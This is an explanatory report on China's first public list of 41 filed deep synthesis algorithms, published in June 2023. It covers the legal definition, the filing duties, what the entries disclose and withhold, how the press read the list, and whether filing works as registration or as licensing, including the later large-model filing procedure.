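# China's first public list of filed deep synthesis algorithms, June 2023

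## What did China's internet regulator publish in June 2023, and why?

On 20 June 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a list of 41 algorithms that generate or alter text, images, audio or video. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and other companies had filed them under rules on "deep synthesis" in force since 10 January. To file (*beian* in Chinese), a company submits required information about an algorithm, and the CAC issues a filing number once it accepts the submission. The regulator also asked companies that had not yet filed to do so as soon as possible, according to Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023). More lists followed every few months. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Second CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm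 Filing List* dates the nineteenth to 30 October 2026.

The notice that carried the list was titled, roughly, "Announcement on Releasing Filing Information for Deep Synthesis Service Algorithms". Han Kun's *新法规目录* (2023), a law firm's monthly index of new Chinese rules, lists it under 20 June. Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations* (2023), a client briefing, gives 23 June, which looks like a mistake. The Global Times story appeared on the afternoon of 20 June, and that date is also in the notice's web address, as cited in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), an analysis by two Han Kun lawyers.

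### Wider than deepfakes

English-language reports mostly explained deep synthesis as "deepfake" technology. The legal definition goes a good deal further. It stands in Article 23 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and takes in any technology that uses deep learning, virtual reality or similar "generation and synthesis" algorithms to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Six groups of examples follow, and the drafters marked them as non-exhaustive:

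- text, including style conversion and question-and-answer dialogue
- speech, such as text-to-speech and voice conversion
- other sound, such as music
- faces, postures and other biometric features in images and video
- everything else in images and video, down to enhancement and restoration
- digital characters and virtual scenes

An algorithm can count as deep synthesis whether or not its output deceives anyone or depicts a real person. This is why the June list could include a customer-service chatbot from the delivery company Meituan, the face-fusion algorithm behind the video app Doupai, and speech recognition from the workplace app DingTalk, which only transcribes voice messages.

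The CAC adopted the Provisions on 3 November 2022 and issued them with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security on 25 November, five days before ChatGPT went online. Their definition of deep synthesis already included conversational text generation, so the rules covered Chinese chatbots without any amendment. This mattered in June 2023 because the CAC's dedicated rules on generative AI were still a draft, which it had released for comment in April and would finalize in July.

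*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) names face-swap apps among the influences on the country's AI rules. The CAC's explanation, according to Global Times, was that criminals had used deep synthesis to spread illegal information, damage people's reputations and commit fraud. Article 1 of the Provisions also lists national security and the promotion of "core socialist values" as aims.

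Providers have other duties besides filing. They must check users' real identities, for instance through a phone number or identity document, before letting them publish anything (Article 9). They must review both what users enter and what the tool produces (Article 10). If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must prompt users to inform the person concerned and to get that person's separate consent (Article 14). All output needs a mark that does not interfere with its use (Article 16), and output that could confuse or mislead the public, such as a cloned voice or a swapped face, needs a conspicuous one (Article 17). No one may remove either mark (Article 18).

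### Who had to file, and how

Those duties bind every provider of deep synthesis services. The filing duty in Article 19, as written, applies to fewer providers. Article 19 sets out no filing procedure, so the CAC took one from *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), the rules on recommendation algorithms that it and three other agencies brought into force on 1 March 2022.

Under the borrowed procedure, a company files through the CAC's online system within ten working days of starting a service. It submits its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. The CAC then has thirty working days to process the filing, but 解 and 赵 put the actual time at two to three months because companies often had to correct their papers. A company has ten working days to update any filed information that changes, and twenty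 working days to cancel the filing if it shuts the service down. A company with a filing number must display it prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information.

Article 19 applies this procedure to service providers "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". Neither set of rules defines the phrase. Lawyers rely on a 2018 regulation about security assessments, which covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, live streaming, mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one) and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or can mobilise people to act. Latham & Watkins thought this wording could cover almost all internet information services. 卢, 李 and colleagues (2023), in *探析生成式 AI 系列（一）*, asked the authorities in early 2023 whether more detailed criteria existed and learned that they did not. In practice, companies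 decided for themselves whether they had to file, though a regulator could also ask them to.

Meituan filed its customer-service chatbot, though it is hard to see how the chatbot shapes public opinion. The registry's first list, in August 2022, raised the same question because it included algorithms for recommending jobs and arranging food deliveries. Linklaters' *China's first batch of algorithm filings revealed* suggested that either companies were keen to show that they complied, or provincial regulators were reading the public-opinion test broadly when companies asked for guidance. The lists do not show which explanation applies, because the entry would look the same in either case.

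The larger change was the second paragraph of Article 19, which extends filing to "technical supporters", the organisations or people that supply the technology behind someone else's deep synthesis service. They must file "with reference to" the rule for providers. The paragraph does not repeat the public-opinion test, so on a literal reading every supplier might have to file, but 卢 and colleagues took the test to apply to suppliers too. The definition of a technical supporter is little help because it amounts to anyone who provides technical support. Latham & Watkins used the June list to work out a more usable definition, under which a technical supporter is a company that sells generation or synthesis to business customers through a programming interface and does not serve the public directly. By the firm's count, technical supporters had filed 8 of the 41 algorithms.

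One company can play both roles. Zhang (2023) reported in *China Unveils First List of 41 Registered Deep Synthesis Algorithms* that the speech-technology company iFlytek filed its speech recognition as a service provider and its large language model, Spark, as a technical supporter. According to the law firm Zhong Lun's filing guide, *Deciphering The AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part I)* (2023), a company that holds both roles for the same algorithm must file it twice, and a business that buys in the technology and offers it to users must file even if its supplier already has. Latham & Watkins found no overlap between the two groups of filings in June, perhaps because no company on the list held both roles for the same algorithm or because companies were not yet filing as the guide advised.

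### In what sense it was a first

Zhang called the list "first-of-its-kind". The headline of a brokerage note by 金 (2023), *首批算法备案清单发布，腾讯云公布行业大模型研发进展，苹果发布 Vision Pro 开发者工具包*, called it the first batch of algorithm filings, without limiting the claim to deep synthesis. That is wrong, because the first batch of algorithm filings had been published ten months earlier.

The CAC had opened its algorithm registry, an online filing system and the lists drawn from it, on 1 March 2022, the day the recommendation-algorithm rules took effect. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) described it as one of the world's earliest experiments in building regulatory tools for AI. The first list, published on 12 August 2022, had 30 algorithms from 24 companies. More lists followed in October 2022, January 2023 and April 2023. Digital Policy Alert recorded 39 more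 algorithms in the April list.

"Generation and synthesis" was one of the registry's categories from the start. By January 2023 the registry held 223 filings, and the percentages that 卢 and colleagues give for each category work out as follows:

| Category | Typical use | Filings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised push | News and video feeds | 117 | 52.47% |
| Search and filtering | Search engines, content screening | 73 | 32.74% |
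| Ranking and selection | Trending-topic charts | 19 | 8.52% |
| Generation and synthesis | Video effects, speech-to-text | 10 | 4.48% |
| Scheduling and decision-making | Matching orders to delivery riders | 4 | 1.79% |

The first list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), included two algorithms in the generation and synthesis category: a tool from the short-video company Kuaishou that edits and regenerates users' pictures and clips, and DingTalk's speech recognition. Algorithms with the same names, from the same two companies, appear in 金's summary of the June 2023 list, so some of what the press reported as new had been public since the previous summer.

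The separate list was also a smaller legal change than it appeared. Chinese lawyers had wondered whether "deep synthesis" and "generation and synthesis" were different things. The law firm Zhong Lun considered a distinction, that the first swaps an existing face and the second creates a new one, but concluded that companies need not apply it when filing. In any case, the CAC's online form has a single option for both, "generation and synthesis (deep synthesis)". Guantao's *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, another law firm's guide, likewise treats deep synthesis as part of the older "generation and synthesis" category and attributes its separate publication to the direction of regulation.

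In June 2023, the CAC published its first separate list for deep synthesis algorithms. The new list also covered technical supporters, whereas every algorithm on the August 2022 list had powered a consumer service. No article in the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires the CAC to publish a list, although Global Times described publication as a requirement. The CAC was continuing a practice it had begun under the 2022 rules.

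### How the press read it

The South China Morning Post in Hong Kong presented the list as a set of permissions. Cai's article, *China publishes white list of deep fake providers to preserve national security*, used the terms "white list" and "approved suppliers", and described the authorities as bringing a fast-moving technology within the scope of national security. The article disclosed that Alibaba, one of the companies on the list, owns the newspaper. "Approved" is a stronger word than "filed", and how far it fits is open to dispute.

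The mainland's state-run Global Times was more positive, and its second article of the day, *Nation lists 41 generative AI development trends* (2023), presented the filings as proof of technological breakthroughs, though a compliance document is weak evidence of that. The article also quoted Wang Peng, a research fellow at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who said the list "clarifies some vague points". He thought it helped to settle which algorithms companies could legitimately use, who could use them and in what cases. That is fair on the scope of the filing duty, because companies could now see that large language models and business-to-business tools belonged in the registry, which the text of Article 19 had not made obvious.

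The brokerage 金 warned that apps "without permission" could be suspended or removed from app stores if they broke the rules. Zhang cited another brokerage, Minsheng Securities, as saying that leading AI companies deserved investors' continued interest.

The list contained 41 algorithms, from 26 companies by 金's count. The earlier Global Times story from that first day mistakenly referred to "41 providers", although the examples it gave were algorithms from Meituan, Kuaishou and Baidu. The South China Morning Post had made a similar mistake the year before, when Feng's *China's internet watchdog receives app algorithm information from Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance* described the first list, which had 30 algorithms, as a list of 30 apps. Linklaters found that those algorithms were used in 37 apps, 11 websites and 4 mini-programs.

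The confusion is easy to fall into because each registry entry is for an algorithm, not a company or product. A company files once for an algorithm that runs in its app, website and mini-program, but files separately for each algorithm within a single app. By January 2023, one company already had 13 filings.

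## What did the 41 entries disclose, and what was withheld?

The June 2023 list has one row for each algorithm, giving six pieces of information: its name, the role in which the company filed it (service provider or technical supporter), the company, the product that uses it, its main purpose and its filing number. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) lists almost the same fields for the registry as a whole, but with the algorithm's category in place of the company's role. Companies also write a short description of the algorithm for the public, but the CAC does not publish anything else they submit.

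When several subsidiaries of a group share an algorithm, the group can have the subsidiary that controls it file it, according to Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*. One group can therefore appear under several names in the company column. Alibaba's algorithms came from its research institute, DAMO Academy, from its shopping site Tmall and from DingTalk. 金's figure of 26 companies probably counts legal entities, in which case fewer than 26 separate businesses had filed.

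### What was on the list

Most of the 41 algorithms produced text, speech or images, as 解 and 赵 noted. The brokerage note by 金 names 22 of them, and Global Times described one more, from the video app Doupai. Sorted by function, the 23 look like this:

| Function | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Dialogue and language models | Baidu's PLATO; iFlytek's Spark; DAMO Academy's open-domain dialogue |
| Customer service | Meituan's telephone bot and online bot; Tmall's bot; DingTalk's bot |
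| Speech | Tencent Cloud's speech synthesis; speech recognition from iFlytek and DingTalk |
| Images | Baidu's text-to-image generation; image synthesis from DAMO Academy and the photo-app company Meitu |
| Faces | Face fusion from Tencent Cloud and Doupai; makeup effects from Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business |
| Video | Kuaishou's short-video generation; effects in Jianying, ByteDance's video editor; virtual backgrounds in Tencent Meeting |
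| Other | DingTalk's translation and its extraction of text from images; DAMO Academy's "interactive multi-capability" synthesis; an algorithm for NetEase's interactive-story platform 易次元 |

Much of this is ordinary software, such as Tencent Meeting's algorithm for replacing video call backgrounds and DingTalk's office tools for translation and text extraction. Alibaba's companies account for eight of the 23, including four from DingTalk, and Tencent has three.

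Besides iFlytek's two filings, one in each role, Zhang gives the role for four entries. Baidu filed its text-to-image algorithm and Kuaishou its short-video algorithm as service providers. Volcano Engine filed its makeup effects and Tencent Cloud its face algorithm as technical supporters. Meituan's bots talk to its own customers and Jianying is a consumer app, so service providers presumably made both of those filings. DAMO Academy's role is harder to guess, because a research institute might supply its algorithms to outside businesses, to Alibaba's own apps or to both.

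ERNIE Bot, Baidu's answer to ChatGPT and the best-known Chinese chatbot at the time, seems not to have been on the list. 金 names two Baidu algorithms, a text-to-image generator and an older dialogue model called PLATO, but does not name every entry, so this alone proves little. However, Trivium China's *Governing the ungovernable* (2023), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, places Baidu's chatbot on the second list, which had 110 entries and which Digital Policy Alert dates to 1 September 2023. Baidu could have filed the same model twice, once in each role, but that seems less likely.

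### One entry: face fusion in Doupai

One entry is for a face-swapping algorithm in Doupai, an app from the Shenzhen company Bighead Bros. Swapped faces were among the abuses that had prompted the rules. According to Global Times' summary of the entry, the algorithm fuses a picture the user uploads with a particular image of a person to produce a face picture or video with the user's features.

Someone who finds their own face in a Doupai clip can use the list to learn which company is responsible for the algorithm, and can compare the listed filing number with the one the app has to display. The entry also makes it fairly clear that the tool puts one person's face on an image of another.

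The entry does not identify the person in the "particular image of a person", who could be a film star, a paid model or another user, and who may or may not have agreed. It also omits whose faces were used to train the algorithm, how often the result goes wrong and for which kinds of face. It is unclear whether Bighead Bros trained a model itself. Tencent Cloud, on the same list, supplied face fusion to other businesses, and Doupai may or may not have been a customer. The list has no column that connects a supplier with the apps that use its technology.

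The entry also omits how Doupai prompts users, as the Deep Synthesis Provisions require, to get consent from the person pictured, and what happens when a user ignores the prompt and uploads a stranger's photograph.

Article 15 of the Provisions, which 解 and 赵 quote in a footnote, requires providers and technical supporters to carry out a security assessment, either themselves or through a professional body, if they offer models, templates or other tools for generating or editing faces and voices. The same duty applies to tools that depict special objects or scenes that may bear on national security, the national image or the public interest. A face-fusion app falls into the first category, so there should be an assessment of the Bighead Bros tool. The list does not show whether Bighead Bros did the assessment itself or hired somebody else, what tests they ran, or what they concluded.

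Other entries are no more detailed. Global Times described iFlytek's speech-recognition algorithm as extracting features from a voice recording and using them to turn a short clip into text, which would describe almost any speech recogniser.

### What the companies gave the regulator

Companies gave the CAC much more information than it published. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau, lists four main documents: a letter of commitment, a statement on how the company fulfils its responsibility for algorithm security, a security self-assessment and the text that the company proposes to make public. Companies submit these, along with several pages of online forms, in three steps.

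The company first identifies itself. According to Pi and colleagues, it submits its business licence, its legal representative's identification, and the identification and proof of employment of the person responsible for the algorithm. It also submits the letter of commitment and the record or licence that websites and apps need to operate in mainland China. This step also includes the statement on responsibility, which Zhong Lun says describes the department in charge of algorithm security and the company's internal policies on self-assessment, monitoring, penalties for violations, emergencies and ethical review. CAC staff check this part by hand and must approve it before the company can go on to the algorithm.

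The second step includes the security self-assessment, the central part of the filing. The company describes the algorithm's workflow, data, model and "intervention strategies", meaning the points at which the company steps in to alter what the algorithm does. It then explains how its service uses the algorithm, assesses the risks, lists its controls and gives its own conclusion on security. Service providers, unlike technical supporters, must also cover content governance, the marking of generated content, the debunking of rumours and the protection of users' rights. 解 and 赵 considered the self-assessment and the statement on responsibility among the more important documents, with fairly substantive content on the company's organisation, policies and safety measures.

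The last part of the filing covers products. A service provider gives the algorithm's "access paths", the routes by which a user reaches it inside an app, and describes what the algorithm does along each one. Pi and colleagues also list the platform, the number of monthly active users, the controls over personalisation and the measures to protect minors. Zhong Lun notes that a technical supporter, which has no such app to describe, submits its plan for technical support instead.

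If Bighead Bros filled in the forms properly, the CAC knows how many people use Doupai in a month, what data went into the face-fusion algorithm, and what the company thinks could go wrong, but the public does not.

The blank forms are less secret than the completed ones. Pi and colleagues collected the CAC's self-assessment templates, of which there is a separate one for each of seven kinds of filing, and compared what they require:

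| Topic in the self-assessment | Service provider (generation and synthesis) | Technical supporter (generation and synthesis) | Personalised recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk mitigation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Users' rights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Governance of content | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diversity of content | No | No | Yes |
| Model security | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data security | Yes | Yes | No |

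Data security appears only in the two templates for generation and synthesis, so on paper the CAC asked the makers of chatbots and face-swap tools about it but not the makers of news feeds. Zhong Lun describes the protection of users' rights as an extra item for service providers, but Pi and colleagues found it in both templates. The CAC may have revised the forms between the two accounts. Pi and colleagues were writing at the end of 2025, and the companies on the June 2023 list may have used earlier versions.

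Whatever the version, the report is a self-assessment. The company chooses the evidence and reaches the verdict on its own algorithm.

### Sheehan and Du's reading of the manual

Outsiders knew much less about these forms in December 2022, when Sheehan and Du published their study of the registry. That was a month before the Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect and six months before the June list, and they worked from filings under the recommendation-algorithm rules. Their study contains no direct evidence about the 41 algorithms, but it is relevant because the deep synthesis companies later filed through the same online system.

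The filings that Sheehan and Du could see were usually a single page with six short answers, under headings such as "Algorithm Fundamentals" and "Algorithm Operating Mechanism". They thought these almost empty of meaningful detail. Their example was "hot search", the chart of trending topics on the social network Weibo. Weibo's public description amounts to a formula:

hot-search score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

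This description may well be accurate, but Weibo did not explain how it measures any of the three kinds of popularity or what determines the coefficient. Sheehan and Du pointed out that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed the rest. If the CAC had received only this description, it would have learned nothing useful about how the algorithm worked or how its makers trained it.

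The registry's user manual, which anyone could download from the landing page, contained screenshots of the filing forms. These showed that companies had to name every open-source and self-built dataset used to train the model and give the specific source of the data. Companies also had to declare whether the algorithm's inputs included biometric or other personal information, and upload the security self-assessment as a PDF. The manual gave the titles of two further sections, "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but did not show their contents.

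Sheehan and Du concluded that registration apparently did not give the government direct access to the algorithms or their code, although some observers had assumed it would. The registry did require more than the public filings suggested, because of the datasets and the self-assessment.

Both findings seem to hold for deep synthesis. Zhong Lun's 2023 guide uses a deep synthesis filing as its worked example, and the self-assessment has to cover data and the model, among other things. The later inventory by Pi and colleagues includes data sources, model architecture and the algorithm's logic, but no source code. Their work also helps with a question that Sheehan and Du had to leave open, whether "security" in the self-assessment meant controlling public expression or addressing problems such as the misuse of generative models and attacks on them. The templates for deep synthesis service providers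 cover both content governance and model security.

### Public descriptions of deep synthesis algorithms

The June list gave each algorithm one table row, but deep synthesis companies also have to publish a description, much as Weibo did. The Guangzhou bureau tells companies to publish the algorithm's basic principle, operating mechanism, use and purpose. Zhong Lun treated this description as a normal part of a deep synthesis filing in 2023, so the companies on the June list should have written one too.

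Some of these descriptions are more informative than Weibo's. Wanxiang, a service that lets people try on clothes virtually, has a page about its deep synthesis algorithms called *算法原理及信息处理情况说明*. Its image tool starts with a photograph of the user. The software computes a set of numbers that represent the user's face, using low-rank adaptation, a way to adjust a large model with a few examples and little computation. A diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing random noise step by step, then generates an image of the user with the chosen clothes and body measurements. A final step corrects the face. Wanxiang also names the models behind its text tool, including Alibaba's open-source Qwen. The list omits this kind of supplier information for Doupai.

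The page has much less detail on safeguards. It includes promises that Wanxiang will follow its agreement with users when handling their faces, and will have users confirm that they hold the rights to other people's material. The description of the image tool includes no error rates or test results and does not identify its training images. The page also dates from after the June list, and one good description does not guarantee that Bighead Bros wrote another.

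The level of detail depends largely on the company. Zhong Lun advised its clients to follow existing industry practice, observing that the CAC had not set detailed requirements for the public text. A company given this advice has little reason to explain more than its competitors do.

### Secrecy and its critics

Zhong Lun also gave the usual reason for withholding details, saying that companies should meet their duty to disclose "without revealing trade secrets or technical know-how". This is a reasonable defence for withholding a model's architecture or the exact weights in a ranking formula, but a weaker one for withholding the fact that an outside body assessed a face-swap tool, which would be of little use to a competitor.

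Zhong Lun did not raise another argument for withholding safeguards, that publishing them helps people get round them. For example, a Doupai user who knew how the app recognised forbidden pictures would know what to change. But this argument applies to only some of the information the CAC keeps, because an error rate is of very little use to someone trying to evade a filter.

One objection to this secrecy is that outsiders cannot check what a company claims. Sheehan and Du contrasted the Chinese filings with "model cards", short public documents in which developers describe a model and often compare its performance across groups of people. Both experts and ordinary readers can use model cards to look for bias. In China, the government and the public get different filings, and the government decides what counts as a risk. The format also makes scrutiny harder, because the CAC issues the lists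 as Word files. Pi and colleagues found no website for searching or filtering the entries, so anyone who wants to compare them has to download the files and compile the data by hand.

Britain's register of algorithms in government allows for fuller disclosure, with publicly searchable online records that have sections for datasets, model performance, risks and impact assessments. The comparison is not quite fair, because the British register covers public bodies, which have fewer commercial secrets than Tencent or Baidu. Publication also doesn't guarantee a complete record. Pi and colleagues examined the entry for a police tool that grades the risk of domestic abuse. The entry listed 46 risk factors and included a commitment to an impact assessment before the tool went into use, but the assessment had still not appeared by 2025. They cite critics who use the term "transparency theater" for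 registers that make a show of openness without giving people real understanding.

Even so, Pi and colleagues could see that the British assessment was missing. If Bighead Bros had left the same gap in its submission on Doupai, only the CAC could have noticed, and it is uncertain how much of the technical parts the CAC would have understood. Pi and colleagues doubted whether the authorities could fully verify such detailed submissions. Sheehan and Du cited a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials.

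## Was a filing a formality or a licence?

Under the rules, a filing in June 2023 was a record of a service that could already be running. The Deep Synthesis Provisions borrowed a procedure that gives providers ten working days after launch to file, whereas a licence would be required before launch. In practice the filing number mattered more than this suggests, because app stores had to check for it. In 2023 the CAC also began to put public chatbots through a second, much tougher procedure. Much of the dispute over whether China licenses AI comes from treating the two procedures as one.

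### What the CAC could refuse

Article 25 of the borrowed rules leaves the regulator little discretion. In Toner, Creemers and Webster's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), the CAC or its provincial office must grant a filing within thirty working days if the company's materials are complete, and turns it down if they are not. No article lets the regulator refuse a complete filing because the algorithm is dangerous or the self-assessment unconvincing. A company that filed on its last permitted day could lawfully run a new service for forty working days, about eight weeks, without a filing number.

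The drafters used stronger wording in Article 13 of the same rules, which requires online news providers to obtain a permit, than in Article 24, which requires only a filing (*beian*). The Chinese state also keeps *beian* records of construction projects, published books and the colours of cars. Sheehan describes such systems as "explicitly not licensing systems", though he adds that the algorithm registry is making the distinction less clear.

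The penalties for not filing are mild. Officials can warn the company and order it to correct the violation. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they suspend the service's information updates and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, a negligible amount for a company the size of Tencent.

The CAC's real leverage came from two powers that don't depend on whether a service has a filing number. Under Article 28 of the same rules, officials can assess an algorithm themselves and set a deadline for fixing any problems they find. Article 21 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions lets the CAC, the telecoms regulator and the police order a company to halt updates, new user accounts or other services if they find a serious security risk.

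Chinese legal scholars still disagree about what kind of act a filing is. 刘 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, wants the law to treat it as a "factual" administrative act, roughly one that puts information on file without itself granting or removing a right. Another law article, *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, similarly proposes giving the agency a duty to receive materials and review procedure. Both are proposals to clarify the law, which has not settled the point.

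### Pressure from app stores

Article 13 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions makes app stores check the security assessment and filing status of deep synthesis apps, and refuse, suspend or remove those that break the rules. The ten-day rule lets a website open first and file afterwards, but if a store asks for a filing number before it lists an app, the developer has to file before launch and wait the two or three months that a filing usually took. Pi and colleagues report that some stores now do this for new apps.

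The best-known removal came on 31 July 2023, when a leading app store operator announced that it was taking down nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. In a notice quoted by 解 and 赵, who do not name the operator, it told developers that deep synthesis technology had to meet permit requirements in China, "including" a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and advised them to get professional help in complying with the Deep Synthesis Provisions. The Provisions were the main rules in force that the operator could cite, because the generative AI rules would not take effect for another two weeks.

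The episode shows that a store could remove an app because of the Deep Synthesis Provisions. It is weaker evidence that the CAC's filing had become a permit. The only licence the operator named comes from a different ministry and does not appear in the Provisions. The apps were also all connected to ChatGPT, and a store might well have wanted to remove a foreign chatbot regardless of its paperwork.

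Companies also had commercial reasons to want a filing number. 解 and 赵 expected customers in tightly regulated industries such as finance, telecoms and healthcare to demand filings from their suppliers. According to Pi and colleagues, Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, ten times the maximum fine for failing to file one.

### Zhang against Sheehan

Two specialists on Chinese AI policy have given nearly opposite accounts of what registration amounts to. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 study by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, presents both. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many AI firms now only need to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, instead of obtaining a licence before they launch. Sheehan writes that regulators came to treat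 registration "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

If Angela Huyue Zhang is right, China regulates lightly and the CAC mostly collects paperwork. On Sheehan's account, the CAC decides which models go online, and it could one day use that power against dangerous capabilities as well as forbidden speech.

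In context, the two accounts are closer than the quotations suggest. Both concern generative AI, and neither describes the deep synthesis filing process in early 2023. Sheehan dates the change to that year's surge of generative AI applications and says the change began as informal exchanges between companies and officials. Angela Huyue Zhang's "now" refers to an easing since late 2023, after a period when companies did need a licence. Both could be right if the CAC tightened its requirements in the summer and relaxed them by the winter.

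Bit Wise's evidence makes that sequence hard to accept. Bit Wise draws on official documents, Chinese legal commentary, and interviews conducted between April and June 2024 with several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. The lawyers said officials were still testing public chatbots before release, months after the supposed easing. They also described what Chinese lawyers call a "dual registration system". The original algorithm filing remained relatively easy and largely a formality, but the CAC had added a separate filing for generative AI services, often called large-model filing, in which officials test the model itself, sometimes over several rounds.

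This largely reconciles the two accounts, since the first procedure can fairly be called registration and the second licensing. But it does not fully explain Angela Huyue Zhang's observation, because the security assessments in question are for generative AI firms and so fall under the second procedure, where Bit Wise's lawyers found the most demanding checks. Perhaps the lawyers in the two studies had different clients or dealt with different provinces.

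### The generative AI service filing

Little of this second procedure is in the law. Article 17 of the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force from 15 August 2023, requires providers of public services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity to carry out a security assessment and to file under the 2022 recommendation-algorithm rules. The Deep Synthesis Provisions contain almost the same requirement. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline consultations and testing that followed. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

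A company usually completes the ordinary algorithm filing first. The Guangzhou bureau's guide then gives six steps for the large-model filing:

1. The company reports to the provincial CAC office and gets a filing form.
2. It prepares its materials, following the form and the office's assessment criteria.
3. It runs its own assessment, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It sends the materials and the accounts to the provincial office.
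5. The provincial office reviews the materials and tests the model's security. If the model falls short, the company rewrites the materials or adjusts the model as the office directs, and submits again. If it passes, the office sends the case to the national CAC.
6. The national CAC reviews the materials again and does its own technical review. It then issues a filing number or makes the company repeat the filing.

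Bit Wise lists five annexes: a security self-assessment, the service agreement, the company's rules for its data annotators, a list of blocked keywords, and test questions for evaluating the model. The Guangzhou bureau also asks for a privacy policy and two kinds of test account, one with the company's additional moderation switched on and one without. By comparing the two, an official can see whether the model itself avoids a forbidden answer or a filter blocks it.

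The CAC has not published what its testers ask. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content control to come first. A draft standard that a Chinese standards body released in October 2023 gives an idea of the targets. As Sheehan summarises it, each training dataset had to contain less than 4 per cent objectionable content, and over 90 per cent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how many prompts on sensitive topics a model could refuse, so a company could not pass by making its chatbot avoid politics. A national standard followed in 2025, and Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for large-model filings.

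The sources disagree about several parts of the process:

- **Who starts it.** In Guangzhou the company approaches the provincial office. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that the process always begins with a request from the CAC after the ordinary filing.
- **What the provinces do.** Guangdong's office tests models. Other accounts have provincial offices merely forwarding documents to Beijing, and Bit Wise suspects that practice varies by province.
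- **Who does the testing.** Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced it to third-party agencies, which Bit Wise could not identify.
- **Which products count.** The Interim Measures exempt services that companies do not offer to the public in mainland China, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials sometimes included products for business customers.

Bit Wise found it equally hard to measure how many models the procedure stops. The CAC had announced 190 successful filings by August 2024, but it does not publish failures. The technology news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, of which about 45 per cent had completed the filing. Some of the rest may never have applied, because 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may not have meant to release them. One lawyer doubted that a company could fail at all, since it can always adjust the model and apply again.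 A company that keeps reapplying without success cannot put its chatbot on the market, yet it has no refusal to appeal against, which is close to what Sheehan meant by withholding acceptance.

A company whose app calls a model that someone else has already filed goes through a lighter process called "registration" (*dengji*). It does not submit a security assessment report, and it receives a launch number instead of a filing number.

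### What inclusion meant for the 41 algorithms

None of the 41 algorithms on the June 2023 list could have gone through the procedure under the Interim Measures, which took effect eight weeks later. An entry shows that the CAC had accepted a company's papers and given the algorithm a number, but not that any official had tried it. Pi and colleagues, who compare the two procedures, describe the review in an ordinary algorithm filing as a procedural check through the online system.

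Several of these companies also cannot have been waiting for permission to launch when they appeared on the June 2023 list. Kuaishou's video tool and DingTalk's speech recognition had apparently been in the registry since August 2022, and both were already in use then.

The language models are harder to judge. Officials were already worried about chatbots in the spring of 2023, and the April draft of the generative AI rules referred to an older security assessment for new technologies that also involved the police. Sheehan does not say in which month the informal talks over model safety began. Officials could therefore have questioned iFlytek about Spark, or Baidu about PLATO, before the list came out, and the published entries would not show whether they had.

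iFlytek had in any case filed Spark as a technical supporter, so that filing covered supplying the model to other businesses and not a chatbot for the public. The distinction mattered for Baidu as well. Bit Wise found that Baidu's ERNIE model has two filings, one as a service provider for the consumer app and website and one as a technical supporter for business products. One of them may therefore have been on the June list after all.

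Outside readers soon confused the two procedures. Digital Policy Alert described the second deep synthesis list, of 1 September 2023, as including authorisation to offer AI chatbots to the public. The CAC had cleared the first group of public chatbots the day before, so the tracker may have conflated the two announcements. The following year, Feng's *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms* still referred to approvals and whitelists.

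### Is the registry pre-market approval?

Pi and colleagues make the strongest claim that the filing was a licence. They call the Chinese system "pre-market approval" and write that deploying an algorithm without a filing number is illegal. For the ordinary filing, this is hard to reconcile with the ten-day rule in Article 24, and they do not discuss the conflict. They use *beian* for the algorithm filing, the large-model filing and the lighter registration, and so attribute pre-market approval to the whole system when it belongs mainly to one part.

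Their description does fit the large-model filing and the experience of a developer whose app store requires a filing number. It might also fit the ordinary filing if officials used the demand for "complete" materials to hold up algorithms they disliked. Companies often had to correct their papers, but the reason could as easily have been a missing document as an objection to the algorithm.

Pi and colleagues studied how the system is supposed to work, mostly from public documents, and they acknowledge that they cannot easily observe how Chinese regulators verify technical submissions. The review might therefore be a serious examination or a formality. Bit Wise's interviews with people who watched companies go through the testing partly answer this for the large-model filing, but no comparable account exists of how officials handled the 41 filings in the first half of 2023.

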